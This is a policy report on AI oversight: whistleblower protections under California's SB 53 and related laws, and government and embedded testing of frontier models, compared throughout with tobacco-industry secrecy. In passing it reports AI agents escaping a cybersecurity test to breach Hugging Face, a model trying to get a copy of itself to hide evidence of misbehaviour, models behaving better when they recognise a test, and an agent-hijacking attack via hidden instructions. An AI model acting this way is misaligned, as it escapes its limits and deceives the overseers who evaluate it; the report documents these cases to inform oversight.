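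Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, circulated its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would replace state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting with federal ones. The federal rules would include frameworks, transparency reports, whistleblower protections and incident reports to the Commerce Department. Registered evaluators would assess developers periodically, and any evaluator who identified an imminent catastrophic risk would have to ensure it was reported to the department within 72 hours.

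That last provision would fill part of the gap in SB 53, because it applies even if no incident has occurred. However, it covers only imminent risks that an evaluator has identified, so a company could still withhold an early result from its own laboratory.

Most of the criticism of the draft concerned its effect on state laws. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would undo most of the flagship laws in the three states and make it very hard for the federal government to halt a dangerous model. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasted the draft with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft pretty reasonable and better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access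 to information, though weaker on rulemaking and emergency powers.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that preemption should be narrow and given in exchange for a national standard stronger than the states could achieve alone. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the language so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He still favoured common federal standards for incident reporting and the public disclosure of testing, the core of SB 53. He also said that the draft did not affect state common law on liability. If so, people could still sue over lies, as smokers could after *Cipollone*.

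The elections of November 2026 made Congress less likely to bar states from passing stricter AI laws than the federal one. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

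Congress may not set a federal minimum standard either. Fifty-six votes are fewer than the sixty usually needed to end a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If Congress deadlocks, the state laws stay in force, and states may pass more. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, unseated a state senator in June and plans to reintroduce the bill next session.

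## What protects an employee who reports a hazard

Most of these disclosure rules depend on the company to describe its own research honestly. The employees who ran the studies also know the results, but whether they tell anyone depends partly on what the company can lawfully do to them afterwards.

### Dangerous but legal

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, so a whistleblower needs a law that forbids retaliation. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (reproduced on FindLaw), bars employers from punishing an employee who reports a violation of a statute or regulation to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. The law protects even an employee who turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

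But a dangerous product may be legal, as cigarettes were. A Philip Morris scientist who took the company's rat results to a state official would have been reporting a hazard but not a violation, so a law worded like section 1102.5 would not have helped. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of the same problem with AI in an open letter in June 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the risks they feared weren't illegal yet.

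Sayidali and colleagues describe the rest of American law as a patchwork. Federal protections for private-sector workers are mostly tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws require a violation. New York's law also protects workers who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no law has been broken, and the state's RAISE Act relies on it to protect AI employees. California's SB 53 gives similar protection, but to fewer people and for far fewer dangers.

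### Who can report what

SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in place and adds section 1107.1 for a smaller group. Any employee of a frontier developer can still report a violation, which now includes a violation of SB 53. Only a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. According to FindLaw, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

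Nobody yet knows how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, describes broad and narrow readings of "covered employee". The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents is slightly wider than the one that governs company reports, because it includes unauthorised access to model weights that damages only property. A broad reading therefore covers anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one covers only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to settle the matter, and until it does, an engineer who finds an alarming result has to guess whether the law protects them.

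The notice requirement may help some employees show that the law covers them. A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at every workplace or by sending each of them a notice every year and getting an acknowledgement. A company that sends individual notices has to decide whom it thinks the law covers, and it would struggle to argue later that someone it had notified was not covered.

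Neither section covers contractors. This is a large omission because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Outside evaluation firms aren't protected either, so they can lose their contracts for reporting what they find. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee.

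Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, but late amendments removed them. When the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, asked Senator Wiener why, he said he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newsroom that companies worried about their trade secrets and bad publicity, and that the more people the law protected, the more of them might use it unfairly. Those are real concerns, but they do not explain why a contractor who tests a model for dangerous capabilities would threaten trade secrets more than an employee doing the same tests.

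### Fifty people, in one incident

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The act doesn't define that phrase, but the whistleblower law for federal civil servants has used almost the same words for decades, and courts have read them generously. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling *The Washington Post* that thin patrols were making a parkway more dangerous. The judges in her case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be, and held in 2010 that the law protected her.

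SB 53 would not have protected Chambers, because extra road deaths happen in separate crashes rather than a single incident. LawAI points out that even when the feared harm is a single incident, an employee who foresees 49 deaths is not protected in reporting it to the government unless the company has also broken a law. New York, by contrast, protects someone who reports significant harm to one person.

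LawAI also criticizes the definition for counting a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The risk that criminals will use a model to attack a power grid is therefore not reportable on that ground, however large the damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen this and warned the government. To be protected under SB 53 for reporting the danger, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that such a breakout could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Some employees might have believed that, but a careful researcher who expected only an embarrassing break-in at another company would have had to keep quiet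 or find a violation of the law to report.

An employee needs only a reasonable belief, not proof, to be protected. The whistleblower section refers to "foundation models" where most of the act says "frontier models", so a covered employee can also report a catastrophic risk from a frontier developer's smaller models.

### Where the report can go

Section 1107.1, in FindLaw's text, protects a report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists, even when the danger is imminent, or to outside experts. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* describes how OpenAI dismissed three researchers, alleging that they had shared information with an outside safety organisation. The section would not have covered that alleged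 disclosure.

The list is unclear in places. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, asks whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", and LawAI isn't sure either. She also asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this hardly matters, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. The list omits OES, which receives the companies' incident reports. Section 1102.5 covers any government agency, so it protects an employee who reports a violation to OES, but it doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

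It is also unclear what an official would do with the report. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly account that combines the reports and omits names, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act. The reports are exempt from the public records law. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. A safety researcher could therefore follow every step and reach an official with no power to address the danger.

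### If the company retaliates anyway

Suppose a developer dismisses a covered employee a month after she reports a hazard to the Attorney General, and blames her poor work. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company, which holds the personnel files, then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a much heavier burden of proof than the usual one in a civil case.

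California already used this test for reports of lawbreaking. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in 2022 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, a case cited in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers. Lawson, a paint salesman, said he had reported his supervisor for having slow-selling paint mixed to the wrong colour. His employer said it had fired him for weak sales. The ruling meant that he did not have to prove the company's explanation was a pretext.

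The dismissed researcher can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, for example to stop the company from removing her. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in effect while the company appeals. The company can still discipline her for reasons unrelated to her report.

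The employee's right to compensation is less certain. Section 1107.1 lets a court award her legal fees but does not mention back pay or damages, and Luskin predicts long disputes about what a winner can claim. LawAI assumes that the existing Labor Code entitles her to damages. Seyfarth confirms that an employer who violates section 1102.5 owes damages on top of a civil penalty, and SB 53 preserves every other remedy under state law. Luskin points to one of these, the common-law claim for a dismissal that violates public policy, which does not depend on the act's thresholds.

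The civil penalty is at most $10,000 for each violation, which is only 0.002% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. It goes to the employee, not the state. By its wording, it applies to violations of section 1102.5, so an employee punished for reporting a danger that breaks no law might not receive even that. SB 53's own fines are larger, but they would apply to retaliation only if the company had promised in its framework not to retaliate, and they might not apply even then.

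Damages are the stronger deterrent because a senior researcher may lose a lot of salary and stock. The San Francisco Public Press objects that SB 53 does not mention contracts that let a company take back a departing employee's shares. The act does bar developers from enforcing any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, and a threat to take back someone's shares for writing to the Attorney General would arguably prevent such a report. The same contract could still forbid the employee from talking to a newspaper. Luskin adds that the act permits agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, so the public might never learn what the researcher found.

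### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" that lets covered employees anonymously report dangers or violations of SB 53. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to provide this process, but the ban on retaliation applies to them too.

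The quarterly reports may be the most useful part. Executives warned in writing cannot easily claim later that they did not know, and a plaintiff could demand the record in court.

The act does not say who runs the channel. LawAI worries that a company could give the job to its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom a report might accuse. Nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to work out who sent a report, and it may find out quickly if only a handful of people have access to the channel. An employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", so section 1107.1 may not protect someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry and is then identified.

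### How disclosure duties help employees

Employees outside the covered group gain the most from the part of SB 53 that made a good deal of corporate secrecy illegal, because section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking. Before 2026, a developer that told the public its model posed no serious risk while its own tests showed otherwise might have broken no law, so an employee who reported the contradiction might not have been protected. Now a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk violates the act. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe the company has made one can report it with section 1102.5's protection, including a programmer or press officer who doesn't work on safety.

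LawAI lists other violations that employees can now report, including a company's failure to notify OES of a critical safety incident, follow its own framework, justify changes to it, or include everything required in a transparency report. The protection also covers staff of smaller frontier developers.

Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation. A researcher can refuse a manager's instruction to leave the worst result out of a system card if the omission would make the summary misleading. Cigarette company scientists were in a weaker position, because a misleading account of smoking research was not in itself an offence they could point to.

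Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against employees who breach lawyer–client privilege or disclose trade secrets. This exception is worrying because an AI company's lawyers could try to make awkward research privileged, as lawyers for the tobacco company Brown and Williamson did. A 2016 federal law shields people from trade-secret lawsuits when they report suspected lawbreaking to an official in confidence, but it does not protect their jobs. Section 1107.1 has no exception for privilege or trade secrets, so an employee it covers has a safer route than a colleague it does not cover who finds the same document.

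### Is the protection worth having?

Luskin thinks the act's vague definitions and narrow qualifications make it "all but unusable for whistleblowers". In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press wrote that the act's dense language gives a misleading impression of broad protection. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group that had supported an early draft, told the paper that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to be sure a risk was large enough to report.

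The newspaper compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways. It found that the federal laws all protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of safety hazards as well as violations. This rather undercuts Wiener's description of SB 53 as a bold new step. The newspaper also found that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, was more protective than SB 53. The comparison is a fair measure of the protections that AI companies avoided.

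SB 53 protects covered employees who speak up before harm occurs, though the newspaper's comparison says it does not. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that list determines who is a covered employee, not what they may report. A catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet. When a reporter asked Wiener whether employees had to wait for harm, he said he thought the law protected them "before or after", which is correct for covered employees.

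LawAI calls SB 53's whistleblower provisions a "partial success", which seems closer to the truth than the critics' view. A member of a safety team who finds that a model can help build a biological weapon can tell the Attorney General, and the burden of proof favors her if the company dismisses her. Other employees can report a false statement about that finding. The critics are right about nearly all other cases. An employee who discovers a slow, cumulative harm is protected in reporting it only if the company has broken some other law, for instance by deceiving its customers, so SB 53 added almost no protection for reporting hazards that resemble smoking.

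### Europe protects more people

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects current and former employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and job applicants. It also covers relatives who might face retaliation at work because of a report. LawAI considers this important in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. California's section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish an employee for a family member's report of lawbreaking, but section 1107.1 has no equivalent for reports of dangers that break no law.

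The directive protects reports of breaches, so on paper it has the same weakness as California's older law. That weakness matters less in Europe because the AI Act's duties on systemic risk cover harms that build up slowly, and ignoring such a risk is a breach. The directive also counts as a breach any conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it.

Employees in Europe can sometimes go to the press as well. The directive protects a public disclosure if the authorities have received a report and taken no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons, and no contract can waive these rights.

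In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the encrypted system lets officials reply with questions without learning the sender's identity. SB 53 does not guarantee anonymity to anyone who writes to the Attorney General.

The Code of Practice adds a commitment that applies whether or not the reported conduct is illegal. Its safety and security chapter says a healthy risk culture includes not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and reminding workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year. The commitment applies only to companies that signed the chapter, and the AI Office, not a dismissed employee, is responsible for holding them to it.

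Most people who study the hazards of frontier models work in California, where European protection may be of little use to them. An employee in San Francisco can report anonymously to the AI Office, but if the employer identifies and dismisses them, they will probably have to rely on American law. Neither California section clearly helps, because section 1107.1 protects reports to the state's Attorney General and federal authorities, not to the AI Office, and section 1102.5 concerns violations of American law.

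### The federal bill

A bill in Congress would fill several of these gaps nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. An employee who discovers a hazard may still have to give the company a chance to respond, because a danger the company is handling properly is not yet a failure to respond.

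The bill also covers independent contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill protects employees who report security vulnerabilities, such as flaws that could let a foreign government steal a model, but offers no financial reward. The bill's sponsors say they want employees to be able to speak to the federal government, "including Congress", which would settle the question SB 53 leaves open.

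Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employees could not sign these rights away. Companies also could not use arbitration agreements made before a dispute to keep it out of court. These provisions would do more than SB 53 does to weaken the contracts a company can use to silence its staff.

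The bill has support but has moved slowly. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate health and labor committee, which has jurisdiction over it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but a year earlier Luskin had described the original bill as covering them.

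In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a full debate but fails if a single senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's bills this way before leaving to campaign. The Legal 500 listed Grassley's bill as still pending on 5 November.

In the House, the draft Great American AI Act contained whistleblower protections. In September, Obernolte told Saxena that he might combine the bills split from it into one package for a floor vote in December. If such a package replaced SB 53's disclosure duties with federal ones, Californian employees would not necessarily lose protection. Section 1102.5 protects reports of both federal and state violations, so they could still report a false statement that broke the new federal law. They would lose protection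 if Congress replaced the state duties with weaker ones.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Several of the whistleblower bill's sponsors are Democrats, whose party will then control both chambers.

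## What testing agreements let governments see

Outsiders who cannot read a company's research can sometimes repeat it if they can get the product. In 1953 Ernst Wynder and his colleagues produced tumours in mice by painting their backs with tar from machine-smoked cigarettes, and they did not need a cigarette company's permission. Researchers can also test some AI models without the developer's permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. DeepSeek had put the models online for anyone to download.

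Outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The American and British governments rely on voluntary testing agreements to get that permission.

### The American agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the institute's parent agency, wrote in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the memoranda would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to send the companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with its British counterpart on recommendations, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

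NIST announced the memoranda without publishing them, so the public does not know who chooses the tests, who owns the results, or whether the institute can publish a finding over a company's objection. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, which suggests that either side could withdraw and no court would stop it.

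The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both memoranda to reflect the administration's priorities. Because the originals were never public, outsiders cannot tell how the terms changed.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These also allow tests before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which leaves the choice to them. Such versions are very useful to a tester because a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will refuse the tester too, which shows that the refusals work but not how much the model knows.

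By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. This is far more access than any official had to Philip Morris's laboratory in Germany. But the agreements concern national security testing, according to the title of the announcement, reposted as OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In practice, national security has mainly meant cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. An institute with that brief has little reason to ask a developer what it knows about a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers, so the agreements are weakest on slow, cumulative harms like those of smoking.

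The newest American arrangement is the hardest to judge. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the administration had not released the framework. There may be good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but they hardly apply to a clause on who may publish the results.

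### What the public has learned from government tests

The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and log into websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI learn how the system was built, and that CAISI attacked the product after its release. Its team found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads take over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

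The test found a flaw that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed, and the public heard about it. But a company has good reason to publicize a flaw that a friendly tester found and that it could then fix. The case shows that voluntary testing can improve a product, though it is weak evidence of what would happen if CAISI found a danger that OpenAI could not fix and did not want to discuss.

Governments have occasionally published less flattering results themselves. In late 2024 the American and British institutes released joint reports on their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. They reported that testers got round the Claude model's built-in safeguards in most cases. A cigarette company of the 1960s would not have let the Surgeon General publish comparable findings about a brand it was about to launch.

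The British institute, UK AISI, also relies on companies' consent. OpenAI calls its agreement with the institute voluntary and says the two have jointly attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse to find weaknesses.

Testers often get little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates from developers' and evaluators' reports. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic launched the model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A week may be enough to find a dangerous capability but is rarely enough to rule one out. A developer that has already set a launch date has a strong incentive to treat a test that found nothing as proof that the model has no dangerous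 capabilities.

The American institute may have become less informative in the second half of 2026. By then it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that it stopped releasing its regular safety assessments around August, has no permanent director, and has had to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could mute findings the industry dislikes. This evidence is thin because HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and the institute has still published some guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it and two security agencies issued ten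 voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government.

It has also helped the company Scale AI build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and reports, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered anyway. No single developer would have been keen to publish that. But guidance and industry-wide averages cannot replace a report on a named model, which readers could compare with the developer's system card.

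### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, most outside testers received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access is too limited and comes too late.

- A developer uses its models internally, often for months before release, and some of the worst accidents could happen then.
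- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do when it raises an alarm. A tester cannot see any of that by questioning the model.
- Models increasingly recognise that they are in a test and may behave better because of it.

Apollo, a company that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack at an earlier stage of development, so nobody testing the final version could have caught it.

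METR reached a similar view in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June 2026. OpenAI had told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) explained that a better-behaved successor might be more alarming, since it could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator would have to examine how the company trained and monitored a model to tell whether it was honest or had learned to hide. METR considers this impossible in an ordinary test before release.

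The analogy with cigarettes understates the problem, because Wynder could learn most of what he needed from a pack of cigarettes, while an evaluator with unlimited use of a finished model would still miss much of what its developer's researchers know. Evaluators therefore need to see the developer's records as well as the model.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

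Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and will check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

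Unlike the government agreements, some of these have published terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in detail. From early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

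Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The second restriction leaves the same gap as California's SB 53, which keeps the summaries about internal models confidential. If the pilot turns up something alarming in a model that OpenAI never releases, the public won't learn of it, though the company's directors will.

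| | US institute's agreements | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Major models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; selected tests and records | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
| Who sets the limits | Not public | OpenAI rules on requests for more | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold some material |
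| Who can publish | Not public | Transluce, after redactions, on released models only | Apollo, after redactions |
| Length | Not public | Six weeks | Four months |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will take part in the pilot. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from them because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering. That promise is useful, but an assessor who is refused information on security grounds will find it hard to prove that the real reason was embarrassment.

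The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantial. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

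A worried engineer whom OpenAI has not approved therefore can't speak to the assessors in confidence. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not cover the conversation. OpenAI also recently dismissed three safety researchers who had dealt with outside evaluators, which will probably discourage other employees from speaking to the assessors.

### Was this the access that Altman promised?

Transluce says that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. In the tobacco cases, memos between colleagues exposed the companies. An assessor who sees only formal documents and interviews only approved people would miss the modern equivalent of those memos.

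METR is also getting less than it wanted. In October it proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, with access to code and infrastructure close to what an employee studying the same questions would have. The agreed scope is narrower, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

Investigators need time as much as access. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, spread over three visits, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones fairly concludes that this is "not exactly a complete study", but the three still published an independent account within weeks of the attack, which nobody did for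 any laboratory experiment at Philip Morris.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes all four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most serious omission. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to disregard its published framework, but it does not assign anyone to check compliance. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to do this, but OpenAI has not asked any of the four to do so.

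### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, so a company could not be taken to court under it for failing to hire an auditor.

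ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four pilots "support our commitments" under the Accord, which it describes as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. The pilots differ greatly from an ordinary audit, though OpenAI's reading of the Accord may be reasonable. A financial auditor compares a company's public statements with its books across the whole business every year, while OpenAI's assessors are studying particular questions for a few weeks or months.

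The government has not explained how it will check compliance, according to HeadTopics. California's SB 53 might unintentionally provide some enforcement. It forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a developer that claimed to have met the Accord when it had not could be making one.

### What voluntary access is worth

The most obvious advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. The American institute had its first two agreements more than a year before SB 53 took effect. The institute can also bring knowledge that private evaluators lack, because officials with security clearances know which details would help someone build a weapon, and a developer may not be allowed to know them. Trust is another advantage. OpenAI told METR about its model's attempts at concealment, and it would probably have said less if it had regarded METR as a prosecutor.

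Developers also have a decent argument for keeping some control, and a law that gave every evaluator whatever it asked for would be reckless. Testers may need both internet access and a model without its usual safeguards, and that combination is dangerous. ITPro has traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by Irregular, an outside testing firm. OpenAI has since said it would review how it handles such requests, including how it isolates the tests and when it stops them.

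None of this requires the company to choose the questions, though, and the tobacco industry's research council was so useful to the industry because the industry controlled the questions. The people assessing OpenAI are also more financially independent than the council's grantees were. Transluce takes no money for its pilot, and METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access and computing credits. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. thezvi thinks its project looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

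The assessors may also tell the public what they could not see, which would have caused problems for the tobacco council. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This discourages withholding by making it visible, but it works only for things an assessor knows to ask for. Someone who had never heard of the sidestream smoke experiments could not have reported that Philip Morris refused to hand over the results.

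The greater weakness is that the company can decline the next agreement. Transluce will finish its six weeks in January 2027 and write its report at about the time it settles the terms of the larger assessment with OpenAI, which can offer broad access, narrow access or none. Transluce may well publish a harsh report anyway, but it will know while writing that its future access depends on the company it is criticising, as will every later evaluator. Illinois's mandatory audits would remove part of that pressure, since a developer could not respond to a bad report by going without an audit, but they do not begin until 2028.

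## Two tobacco cases tested against the new rules

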